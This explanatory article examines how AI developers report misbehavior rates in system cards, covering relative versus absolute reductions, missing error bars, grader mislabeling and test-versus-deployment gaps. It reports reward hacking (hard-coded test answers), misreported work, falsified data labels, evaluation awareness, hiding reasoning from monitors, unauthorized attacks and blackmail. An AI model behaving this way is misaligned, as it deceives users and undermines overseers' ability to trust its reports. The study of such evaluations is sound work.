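# Relative reductions, small samples and missing error bars in reported AI misbehavior rates

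## What a reported misbehavior rate is made of

Companies that build large language models test each new model for unwanted behavior, such as cheating on a task or helping with a crime, and publish many of the results as percentages. A misbehavior rate is the share of runs, tasks or conversations in which a judge of some kind found that the model misbehaved. If the judge finds cheating in 12 of 100 attempts at a set of programming tasks, the misbehavior rate on that set is 12%.

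Most of these rates appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, safety and behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 devotes 13 of its more than 120 pages to cheating on tasks. Anthropic (2026) covered the same subject in the card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Far more people read the launch post, a short announcement that may reduce a chapter of the card to a sentence. In its May 2025 announcement of the two Claude 4 models, Anthropic addressed the use of shortcuts or loopholes to complete tasks, and wrote that both models are "65% less likely to engage in this behavior than Sonnet 3.7", an earlier model. The figure applies to "agentic tasks that are particularly susceptible to shortcuts and loopholes". In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps on its own, editing files and running programs.

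Such shortcuts are called reward hacking, which means satisfying the literal check on a task, such as passing its tests, while defeating the task's purpose. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces the habit to training, which strengthens whatever scores well on a measure that only stands in for what people want. The 2025 system card gives an example. Anthropic's testers asked Claude Opus 4 for a function that computes integrals and supplied four tests. They deliberately set the expected answer in the fourth to 0.152621, when the correct value is about 0.8427. The model wrote a correct function, which failed the fourth test. After many other edits, it added a line that recognized the expression in that test and scaled the result down to 0.152621. The function then passed all four tests but gave a wrong answer for that expression.

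### The parts of a rate

A reported misbehavior rate is the number of flagged runs divided by a denominator. It can change with the model version, the scenarios, the number of runs or the grader.

The model version includes the model's name, the snapshot tested (developers save several during training) and the mode it ran in. When Anthropic put plainly harmful requests to Claude Opus 4, the model gave harmless replies to 97.92% of them in its standard mode and 98.94% in "extended thinking", where it reasons for longer before it answers. The rate of harmful replies was therefore 2.08% in standard mode and about half that, 1.06%, in extended thinking. Instructions can also change a model's behavior. After the testers added a request not to hard-code any test cases, Claude Opus 4 left the faulty integral test alone and told the user about it.

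A scenario is one test situation or task. For one group of scenarios, Anthropic wrote requests like those of real users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, but made each one impossible with a flaw such as a bug in a test or a missing software component. A run is one attempt by a model at one scenario. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may report a broken test in one run and hack it in the next. Testers therefore have to run each scenario several times to learn how often the model does either. For example, 10 scenarios with 5 attempts each make 50 runs.

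The grader is the person, program or language model that decides whether a run counts as misbehavior. A program can run the model's code on hidden tests, which the model could not tailor its answer to. A language model can read the record of the run and look for signs of gaming. These methods can disagree. On one set of coding problems, Anthropic measured Sonnet 3.7's hacking rate at 44% with an automatic classifier and 23% with hidden tests.

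The remaining parts are the count and the number the developer divides it by. Rogero describes a test in which Cursor, a maker of coding software, had an auditor model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks. The auditor classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known answer. Dividing the same count by all 731 runs, instead of by the number of successes, would give a different percentage, and a reader who remembers only "63%" will probably attach it to the wrong total.

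### From raw runs to a launch post

Suppose a developer writes 40 coding tasks, each with one faulty test that a model can pass only by cheating. An older and a newer model each attempt every task five times. Twenty runs of each model time out, and the developer discards them. A language model then reads the records of the remaining runs and flags those in which the tested model cheated.

| Invented test | Older model | Newer model |
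|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40 | 40 |
| Runs started | 200 | 200 |
| Runs graded | 180 | 180 |
| Runs flagged | 45 | 18 |
| Misbehavior rate | 25% | 10% |

The developer starts with 360 complete records of what the models did. Grading reduces each record to a yes or a no, which can discard a lot of detail. In the transcripts that Anthropic published for the integral task, Sonnet 3.7 wrote fixed answers for all four tests, while Claude Opus 4 tampered with one and told the user that that test's expected value looked wrong. A yes-or-no label for special-casing would be the same for both runs.

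Adding up the labels gives totals of 45 and 18 flagged runs, but the totals don't show which tasks those runs came from. The newer model's 18 flagged runs might come from 18 different tasks, or from four tasks that it games almost every time. In the second case, the developer has learned a good deal about those four tasks but little about the model's general habits.

Division then gives 25% and 10%. These percentages don't show the size of the test, since 2 flagged runs out of 20 also make 10%. They also don show how many runs were discarded. If the developer had kept those runs in the denominator as unflagged, the newer model's rate would have been 9%, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which choice the developer made.

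Next comes the comparison. The baseline is the rate of the earlier model or condition with which the developer compares the new rate, here 25%. The absolute reduction is the fall in percentage points, here 15. The relative reduction is that fall as a share of the baseline:

(25 − 10) / 25 = 60%

If the developer prints only the relative reduction, both rates vanish, and a fall from 2.5% to 1% would look the same.

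The launch post finally announces that the new model is "60% less likely to game tests", but readers cannot reconstruct any row of the table from that figure alone. Nothing written along the way was false, but the post leaves out the mode in which the models ran, the number of tasks and the identity of the grader. Unless the writer adds a qualifier, it also leaves out the fact that every task contained a trap.

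A published rate can include details about its sample size and margin of error. The 2025 system card gives Claude Opus 4's overall rate of harmless replies on harmful-request tests as 98.43%, plus or minus 0.30 points, and mentions an automatic grader and tens of thousands of prompts. The same document's table of reward hacking rates has neither run counts nor margins of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic, had already recommended printing the number of questions next to each score and, below the score, its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves it. In the paper's made-up example, the standard error is 0.7 points for a score on 5,000 questions and 3.2 points for a score on 164, a difference readers couldn't see from the scores alone.

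### Chance, wrong labels and the distance to ordinary use

Even with the whole table published, the newer model's 10% could be off for three largely unrelated reasons. The developer may have gotten an unrepresentative set of runs by chance, the grader may have mislabeled some of them, and the test tasks may differ from the work people give the model. A confidence interval, the range that careful reports print around a rate, normally covers only the error due to chance.

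Miller treats a test as an experiment whose questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population. Another draw of 40 tasks, or another five attempts at the same 40, would probably not produce exactly 18 flagged runs again. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analyzing such tests, warns that the results of two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

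A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For 18 flagged runs out of 180, it extends from about 6% to about 14% if the runs are independent, which five attempts at one task seldom are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a given range either contains the true value or does not, and that the 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many studies. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 6% and 14%. If two equally precise studies measure the same quantity, the first study's interval has only an 83% chance of containing the second study's estimate, even under ideal conditions. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misunderstandings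 of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience and substantial education.

The width of an interval also depends on which true value it is meant to cover. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions as well as variation between attempts. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly on the population. Similarly, the invented 10% misbehavior rate may describe these 40 tasks or all tasks of the same kind, and the developer should say which before reporting a range.

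Wrong labels cause a different kind of error, which more runs would not fix. Suppose a programmer reads all 180 records of the newer model and finds that 3 of the 18 flagged runs were innocent and that the grader missed 9 hacks among the other 162. The correct count is then 24, and the rate is 13.3% instead of 10%. With 18,000 independent runs and a grader that errs at the same rates, the 95% interval would shrink to less than half a percentage point on either side of 10%, leaving the correct 13.3% well outside it. Greenland and colleagues stress that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, and the usual calculation assumes that the labels are correct.

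Label errors can also distort the comparison if the grader misses a larger share of the newer model's hacks than of the older one's. Rogero reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, which are presumably harder to spot.

Even with a perfect grader and unlimited runs, the invented test could not establish how often the model games tasks in ordinary use. Every task in the test contains a trap, so its 10% is a rate among tasks with traps. If one ordinary task in 50 contained such a trap, and the model gamed nothing else, the rate in ordinary use would be 0.2%. The rate could also be higher than 10%, since real projects may contain temptations that the developer didn't think to include.

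NIST's wider population consists of questions similar to those already in the test, so results for it don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. That evidence has to come from ordinary use or from tasks that closely match it. Rogero cites two recent findings that show how widely published figures can differ. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Transluce, a research organization, examined transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success or evaded monitoring, and classed nearly 2% as severe. The studies counted different behavior and set different thresholds, so the ratio between their figures is meaningless. Evidence of a gap between tests and ordinary use is somewhat more direct for capabilities. *NIST benchmark reliability*,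 a comment from Princeton on NIST's draft guidance for AI testing, drew on more than 500 test runs of 14 models and judged the results consistent with field reports that AI agents do less well in deployment than on benchmarks, though it called its findings preliminary.

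## Three views of what the published figures are worth

Developers and outside researchers disagree about how far to trust misbehavior rates. Many developers use them mainly to check whether a new model behaves better than the last one. Miller and others who write on the statistics of AI testing treat each rate as an estimate and object to comparisons without a margin of error. A third group doubts that the tests measure the tendency people worry about, however carefully the developer counts. These groups overlap. Miller wrote his paper at Anthropic, and OpenAI published an outside evaluator's doubts in its own system card.

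### Rates as instruments for tracking

Misbehavior rates can show the direction of change correctly even if every rate is wrong, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy still shows whether its owner is losing weight. Developers who track these rates rely on this. If they run the same tests with the same grader on each new model, many of the errors should be about the same each time.

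Claude Sonnet 3.7 had tended to game coding tests, so Anthropic wrote new reward hacking evaluations and ran them throughout the training of the Claude 4 models "as an early warning system for similar concerning trends". For one of them, staff hand-picked hard coding problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had sometimes cheated, and checked that each had a reasonable solution without cheating. Such a test has to detect the return of a known problem, but its rate need not match the rate of cheating in ordinary use. Anthropic was also fixing exploitable training tasks and adjusting the reward signal at the time, and engineers could use a rising rate to decide where another fix was needed.

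Agreement among several tests adds to the case. Anthropic's table of results has six columns, and Claude Opus 4 has a lower rate than Sonnet 3.7 in every one. Some of the gaps are wide (9% against 44%), and one is narrow (2% against 4%). If the two models behaved alike and the six comparisons were independent, Opus 4 would have about a 1 in 64 chance of being lower in all six. The agreement is weaker evidence than that because the comparisons aren't independent. Two columns come from grading the same coding problems, and two others use the same impossible tasks. But the agreement still gives the narrow gap some support it would not have alone.

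The finding that the new models cheat less than the old one also held up when Anthropic corrected a mistake. On impossible tasks with an instruction against hacking, a revised edition of the card raised Opus 4's rate from 5% to 19% and lowered Sonnet 4's from 10% to 7%. Both stayed far below Sonnet 3.7's 80%. But the correction reversed the order of the two new models on that test, so the first edition would have misled a reader choosing between them. The caption under the table still names Opus 4 as the better one.

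OpenAI, too, asks its readers to look at comparisons. Many of the safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consist of conversations that earlier models handled badly, and the company warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It includes the older models' scores to show relative performance, but advises against comparing scores across cards because graders, datasets and policies change. In a test of whether models misreport their coding work, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so at four times Astra's rate, and it does not expect these rates to match those in production.

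The card's largest comparison uses 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI staff gave to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the final turn, had both models continue from there, and ran an automatic monitor over the results. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73. Because both models faced the same tasks, a change in what people asked for cannot explain the difference, as it could in a comparison of real traffic from two different months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for the launch, reports "roughly half as many flags" in support of the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. However, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, an increase that a total alone would have hidden.

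Developers also judge risk by comparing new models with earlier ones. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated overall alignment risk, the danger from a model's own unwanted aims, as very low. Its reasons were that it had already given that rating to Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall, and that it found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Such a comparison can show that a model is no worse than an earlier one, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier rating, so that rating needs separate evidence.

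### Rates as estimates

Miller agrees that a score means little unless it is compared with another model's. But he complains that evaluators make this comparison with a "highest number is best" mentality, without asking whether chance could explain the gap. He adds that writers on evaluations have largely ignored what other sciences know about analyzing experiments.

He illustrates the danger with invented scores for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real tests: MATH (mathematical reasoning), HumanEval (programming) and MGSM (grade-school math in several languages).

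| Test | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead, in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only the MATH interval excludes zero, and Galleon leads on that test. Anyone who counts wins would still pick Dreadnought, which leads on the other two tests by wider margins, but both of those intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no difference. Someone who tracks direction can fairly reply that six wins out of six are better evidence than two out of three. Without the intervals, though, readers can't tell which of the six wins are informative.

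Reporting a margin of error can also strengthen a developer's claim. Miller shows that comparing two models question by question usually gives a smaller margin than comparing their overall scores. NIST found that a common calculation overstates the margin when the evaluator is interested only in the questions on the test. A result published without a margin of error may therefore be either solid or shaky.

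Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, "take it as read that LLM evals should come with error bars" but argue that the usual ones are too narrow on small tests. The usual method, which Miller recommends, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few results. The researchers simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true rates and checked how often the error bars contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The problem matters more as developers turn to specialized tests, which cost a lot to write and often have only tens or hundreds of questions.

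The usual formula for a confidence interval fails most visibly when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a model gets every question wrong, or a grader flags no runs, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. Reports of misbehavior often include rates of zero. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI wrote that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in a test with very hard or impossible tasks, and that Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI did not give the number of attempts alongside these rates, so readers cannot calculate a better interval themselves.

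OpenAI reports 95% intervals for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, but reports none in the same document's table of harmful outcomes in simulated office work. When the models ran without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra's rate was below Sol's in all seven categories of harm. For unauthorized transactions, the rates were 6.8% for Astra and 38.0% for Sol. For circumventing restrictions, they were 0.0% and 0.4%, a difference that could come from a handful of runs.

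Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) write in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that results can be "difficult or impossible to interpret" when evaluators leave assumptions unstated or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. They recommend that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model of their test. When they applied this approach to results from 22 language models on three public benchmarks, in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. It also needs more assumptions, which evaluators would have to disclose and check. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

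### Doubts about what the tests measure

Apollo Research tests models for developers, who publish its findings in their system cards. *Scheming research*, which lists this work, includes strategic deception and sabotage among the behaviors Apollo looked for in GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had access to a nearly finished version of Astra for three days. In one task, a simulated study of AI model welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100.

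Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference. Assuming independent runs, the standard 95% intervals calculated from the counts are about 0.1% to 0.3% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol. Apollo still concluded, in the passage OpenAI printed, that low rates in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

Apollo's reasons were the short testing period and Astra's high rate of evaluation awareness, meaning how often its written reasoning stated that it was being tested. Such statements appeared in 27.7% of samples from the older GPT-5.5 and 41.1% of Astra's at the same high reasoning-effort setting, and in 50.6% of Astra's at the maximum setting. Apollo had no access to Sol's written reasoning. A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Another 10,000 runs would narrow the confidence interval for the model's behavior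 in tests but add little information about its behavior elsewhere.

OpenAI has partly addressed the concern about evaluation awareness. In its simulation of Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown signs of it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But the filter catches only awareness that a model writes down, and OpenAI also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

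Awareness of being tested could also raise a rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones.

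*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), an earlier paper from the same institute, makes a broader case against tests of "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't want. It mostly criticizes alarming claims, whereas Apollo declined to endorse a reassuring one. The paper compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers collected such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace counted a great deal, but he first had to decide which more mundane explanation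 the counts should rule out.

Summerfield and colleagues think that many studies of scheming skip that step. In one kind of experiment, researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, then ask it to shut down, and report its occasional failure to comply as resistance to shutdown. But the two instructions conflict. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way if it then learned that another was better, and nobody would be alarmed. In a well-known test in which models blackmailed an employee, the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal. Summerfield and colleagues argue that we can learn little from the resulting rate about how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived setting.

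They anticipate the objection that a model capable of scheming is dangerous however rarely it schemes. They agree that the capability is a risk, but consider it a smaller one if the model follows instructions. They disagree that high stakes justify accepting weak evidence, because claims that later prove unfounded would damage the whole field. But they concede that models change so quickly that a rough early report is sometimes more useful than a careful late one.

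Summerfield and colleagues accept the use of statistics. They ask for measured frequencies, control conditions and allowance for measurement error, much as Miller would. Their objection is also stronger for some tests than for others. Calling a model deceptive requires claiming that it represents one thing as true while stating another, but a programmer can establish that a model hard-coded the answer to a faulty test by reading the code. Testers have also begun to model scenarios on real events, which makes them less arbitrary. The institute, for example, based its hacking challenges on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects.

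### The disputed questions

The three views part on five questions.

1. Is a percentage reduction worth anything without the starting rate, if all the reader wants is the direction of change?
2. How large a gap between two models could chance alone produce when each made only a few dozen or a few hundred runs?
3. Do 1,000 runs of ten scenarios amount to 1,000 pieces of evidence, or to something closer to ten?
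4. Can a comparison be trusted when the grader mislabels some runs, and perhaps mislabels one model's runs more often than the other's?
5. Does a lower rate on tasks that a developer selected or built for testing mean a lower rate in ordinary use?

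## What a percentage reduction says when the starting rate is missing

A relative reduction shows how two rates compare but not how large either of them is. If a new model misbehaves 65% less often than an old one, then:

new rate = 0.35 × baseline

absolute reduction = 0.65 × baseline

A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 80% to 28% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. Without the starting rate, readers can tell only that the new rate is at most 35%, because the starting rate cannot exceed 100%.

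Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent 20 tasks a week, or about 1,000 a year. If the rates are 80% and 28%, the old model games 16 tasks a week and the new one five or six. The upgrade prevents about 520 bad results a year, but the programmer still has to check the work because more than a quarter of the results are bad. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.035%, the old model games one task a year and the new one about one every three years. The programmer would hardly notice this change, and has reason to care about it only if a single gamed task could do serious damage.

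Doctors express the same contrast as the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a drug for one of them to benefit. The equivalent here is how many tasks the programmer must move to the new model to avoid one gamed task, which is about 2 in the first case and about 1,540 in the second.

In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, the rate of serious flags works out to 0.13% for Sol and 0.06% for Astra. "Roughly half as many flags" describes that drop accurately, but it would describe a drop from 80% to 40% equally well. The difference of 0.07 percentage points matters little to one programmer, but over ten million tasks it would mean about 7,000 fewer serious incidents, so a developer has good reason to pursue it.

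Readers who only want to know the direction of change hardly need the baseline, since a 65% reduction is a fall from any starting rate. But without the baseline, they can't judge whether the fall was due to chance, because a drop from 20 flagged runs to 7 and a drop from 2,000 to 700 are both 65% reductions. They also can't tell from the reduction alone whether the problem has become rare or whether the improvement is worth a higher price.

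### The Claude 4 figures

Anthropic's launch post gave no baseline for the 65%, but the system card from the same release included one. The card lists six rates for each model: two for the hack-prone coding problems, two for the impossible tasks and two for environments in which Anthropic trained the models. The "anti-hack prompt" is the added instruction not to hard-code test cases. The rates below come from the original May 2025 edition, and the two right-hand columns are calculated from them.

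| Measure | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4's relative reduction | Opus 4's absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone problems, classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% | 80% | 35 points |
| Hack-prone problems, hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% | 43% | 10 points |
| Impossible tasks, no added prompt | 78% | 47% | 45% | 40% | 31 points |
| Impossible tasks, anti-hack prompt | 80% | 5% | 10% | 94% | 75 points |
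| Training environment 1 | 54% | 15% | 13% | 72% | 39 points |
| Training environment 2 | 4% | 2% | 2% | 50% | 2 points |

Opus 4's six relative reductions range from 40% to 94%, and none is close to 65%. The relative and absolute columns also rank the improvements differently. Opus 4's relative reduction was larger in the second training environment (50%) than on impossible tasks without the added prompt (40%), but in percentage points the reduction on the impossible tasks was about fifteen times as large. Rounding alone also makes the 50% uncertain. It is calculated from a drop from 4% to 2%, and the unrounded drop could be anywhere between 3.5% to 2.5% (a 29% reduction) and 4.5% to 1.5% (a 67% reduction).

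The card's text summarizes the table as "an average 67% decrease" for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic probably averaged each model's six rates and then compared the averages, which are 47.2% for Sonnet 3.7, 15.2% for Opus 4 and 14.3% for Sonnet 4. This method gives reductions of 67.8% and 69.6%, which fit the card's figures, allowing for rounding, and a chart in the same chapter also shows averaged hacking rates. Averaging the six relative reductions instead gives 63% for Opus 4 and 66% for Sonnet 4.

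The two methods give different results because comparing the average rates gives more weight to measures with high baselines. Sonnet 3.7's six rates add up to 283, and the impossible tasks with the anti-hack prompt contribute 80 of that, or 28% of the weight. The second training environment, with a baseline of 4%, gets about 1%. Averaging the reductions gives each measure a sixth. Both methods are valid. Comparing the average rates shows how much less hacking there would be in a workload drawn equally from the six measures, and averaging the reductions shows how far the rate fell on a typical measure. But no user's workload is an equal mix of impossible tasks and Anthropic's training environments, so users have no particular reason to prefer either result.

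Anthropic has not said how it calculated the 65% in the launch post. The post refers to agentic tasks, and the card uses "agentic" for the impossible tasks. On those two measures alone, the average rate is 67% lower for Opus 4 and 65% lower for Sonnet 4, so Anthropic may have quoted the smaller figure for both models. This is a guess, and other selections from the table could produce the same number.

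### The correction

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic published the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum to the May card covering a new model, Claude Opus 4.1. A footnote reported that some of the May figures had changed, and on September 2 Anthropic put the new figures into the original card. It corrected the rates with the anti-hack prompt to 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4, and raised both models' rates without the prompt to 51%. Anthropic called the increases to 51% minor and attributed them to a larger sample, but did not give the size of either sample.

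The effect on the headline depends on how one computes it.

| Calculation from the rounded rates | Opus 4, original | Opus 4, corrected | Sonnet 4, original | Sonnet 4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare average rates, all six measures | 67.8% | 61.5% | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| Average the six relative reductions | 63.1% | 59.4% | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Compare average rates, impossible tasks only | 67.1% | 55.7% | 65.2% | 63.3% |
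| Compare average rates, leaving out the anti-hack prompt | 57.6% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

Opus 4's overall reduction drops by about six points on the card's probable method, and five of those come from the one incorrect cell. The corrected figure for Opus 4 doesn't reach 65% on any of the four calculations, while Sonnet 4's still does on two. The last row shows how much the choice of measures matters even without any error. From the original figures, a user who never adds an anti-hack prompt could reasonably have expected a reduction of 58% from Opus 4 instead of 68%.

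The revised card still gives Opus 4's average decrease as 67%, and its caption still lists the anti-hack prompt's reduction in hacking as "over 9×" for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. Those ratios came from the old cells, 47% against 5% and 45% against 10%. The corrected cells give about 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4, so the caption now shows the wrong model as more responsive to instructions. When the denominator is very small, a modest change in it can change the ratio a lot. Moving a rate from 5% to 19% changes it by 14 points, which is less than a fifth of Sonnet 3.7's 80%, but it divides the reported effect of the prompt by more than three.

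Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough data for anyone to do this arithmetic. If it had published only the 65%, outsiders would have had no table cell to correct and could not have seen which conclusions the error affected.

The addendum also shows how an average can hide regressions. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had the same average hacking rate as Opus 4, and the printed figures confirm this, since each model's six percentages add up to 109. Yet Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on four of the six measures, and its one sizable improvement, from 15% to 10% in the first training environment, offset those increases. Averaging the six relative changes instead gives an increase of about 9%, mainly because the rate in the second environment rose from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase. Anthropic cited the slight regressions in judging that the new model might be somewhat more likely to hack in deployment.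 A reader told only that the average had not changed could not evaluate that judgment.

### Claims that come with a starting rate

The same launch post has a claim with a baseline. Anthropic relayed a report from iGent, a customer, that Sonnet 4 had reduced errors in navigating a codebase "from 20% to near zero". The post gives no method for the figure and "near zero" is vague, but the claim is more informative than the one about shortcuts. The absolute reduction is 19 points if near zero means 1%, and 19.9 points if it means 0.1%. Either way, a user learns that about one attempt in five used to go wrong and that hardly any do now. A ratio alone would have depended much more on the meaning of "near zero", since errors are 20 times rarer at 1% and 200 times rarer at 0.1%.

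Apollo Research's counts of falsified data labels, 36 in 100 runs for Sol and 17 in 10,000 for Astra, are better still. They give a relative reduction of 99.5% and also show that the behavior went from common to rare in that test.

Refusal rates in the Claude 4 card fell by a larger percentage than the headline 65%, but from a much lower starting rate. Anthropic tested how often each model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home. Sonnet 3.7 refused 0.45% of them and Opus 4 refused 0.07%, with margins of 0.20 and 0.07 points. That is a relative reduction of 84%, but an absolute reduction of about four requests in a thousand, compared with a fall of 29 points in the average hacking rate on the corrected table.

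Ratios also make small changes for the worse look large. On plainly harmful requests, Opus 4 gave a harmful reply 1.57% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 did so 1.04% of the time. Expressed as a relative change, the form used in the announcement, that is a 51% increase. In extended thinking mode, Opus 4 was about three times as likely to give a harmful reply, at 1.06% against 0.35%. Anthropic wrote that the models "performed similarly" and described Opus 4's rate as slightly higher, which is fair for a difference of half a point. The safeguards it released with Opus 4 narrowed the gap. But Anthropic reported the large improvement as a ratio in the announcement and the small deterioration as a pair of rates in the card, so anyone who compared the announcement's 65% with the card's "slightly higher" would be comparing a ratio with a difference.

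### How readers judge relative figures

Medical researchers have studied for decades how people react to relative and absolute risks. In the most realistic experiment, reported in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) worked with the BBC to publish two versions of a real news story from March 2019 about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. One version reported that eating mushrooms more than twice a week lowered the chances of impairment by 50%. The other gave the rates of diagnosis, about 9 in 100 among those who ate the most mushrooms and 19 in 100 among those who ate the fewest. The news site assigned readers to a version at random where their browser settings allowed it, and 1,093 of them completed a survey.

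The researchers asked 189 people who had seen only "50%" to estimate the two underlying risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to the true risks, but 97% of them got the figures wrong, and the median error was 11 points for the higher risk and 6 points for the lower one. Thirty gave numbers that implied mushrooms raised the risk. Among people who had read the version with both rates and only had to remember them, the median error was zero. Remembering is easier than guessing, but that is also the practical difference between the formats. Readers found the two versions equally interesting and, on the whole, equally easy to understand, which weakens the argument that giving both rates would put people off.

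Farmer and colleagues attribute the good group result to errors that canceled out, and warn that this might not happen with rarer or more obscure risks. Few newspaper readers have any idea how often a coding agent rigs a test, though many have some idea of how common failing memory is. Even the Claude 4 card's rates for Sonnet 3.7 range from 4% to 80%, depending on the measure.

The format also affects people's decisions. In one trial that Farmer and colleagues cite, 94% of doctors agreed that a new drug was effective when they saw its effect on mortality as a relative reduction, and 68% agreed when they saw the same effect as a fall of 2 percentage points. In an older study of patients, 57% chose a medicine described in relative terms and 15% chose it when it was described in absolute terms. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research for Cochrane, an organization that assesses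 medical evidence, in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*. They concluded that people may perceive relative reductions as larger and are more likely to find them persuasive. They were not certain whether the format helps or hinders decisions that fit people's own values.

An absolute format can bias judgment the other way. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* describes a survey in which primary care doctors imagined themselves as patients. Of 132 doctors, 90 would take a drug to halve their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, but only 25 of 136 would take one to raise their chance of avoiding it from 98% to 99%. Both offers describe the same fall in risk, from 2% to 1%. Developers who report the share of harmless replies use the second format, and 98.43% and 98.96% look about equal to most people, even though one model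 gave about 50% more harmful replies than the other.

Readers may misunderstand a relative reduction even when they are given the baseline. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) gave 101 dentists in Rio de Janeiro an invented scenario in which 4 of every 100 patients with gum disease lose several teeth without treatment. Treatment prevents this in one of the four, or in two if the dentist adds antibiotics. Of the dentists given the baseline and the relative reductions of 25% and 50%, 69% believed that treatment would save at least 20 patients in 100. Many had evidently applied the percentages to all the patients instead of to the four at risk. Of those given plain counts instead, 45% made an error of that size, often by crediting the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth. About a quarter of the first group and a third of the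 second answered both questions correctly.

People may also pay little attention to the size of a relative reduction. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, asked 1,519 Danes whether they would take a drug that lowered their risk of a heart attack, and varied the reduction from 10% to 60%. About 49% accepted when the reduction was 10%, and between 58% and 60% accepted at every larger reduction. Half of the respondents were also told that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years, but this made no significant difference to how many accepted. At that baseline, the drug would benefit 1 patient in 1,000 at the smallest reduction and 6 in 1,000 at the largest.

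These people were judging treatments, not software, and readers of a system card are probably more comfortable with numbers than the average Dane over 40. But doctors and dentists were also affected. The safest approach for a developer is to print both rates and the difference between them, so that readers don't have to calculate them. None of these experiments tested that combination, so its advantage over giving a baseline and a percentage reduction is plausible but unproven.

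### When a ratio carries over to another setting

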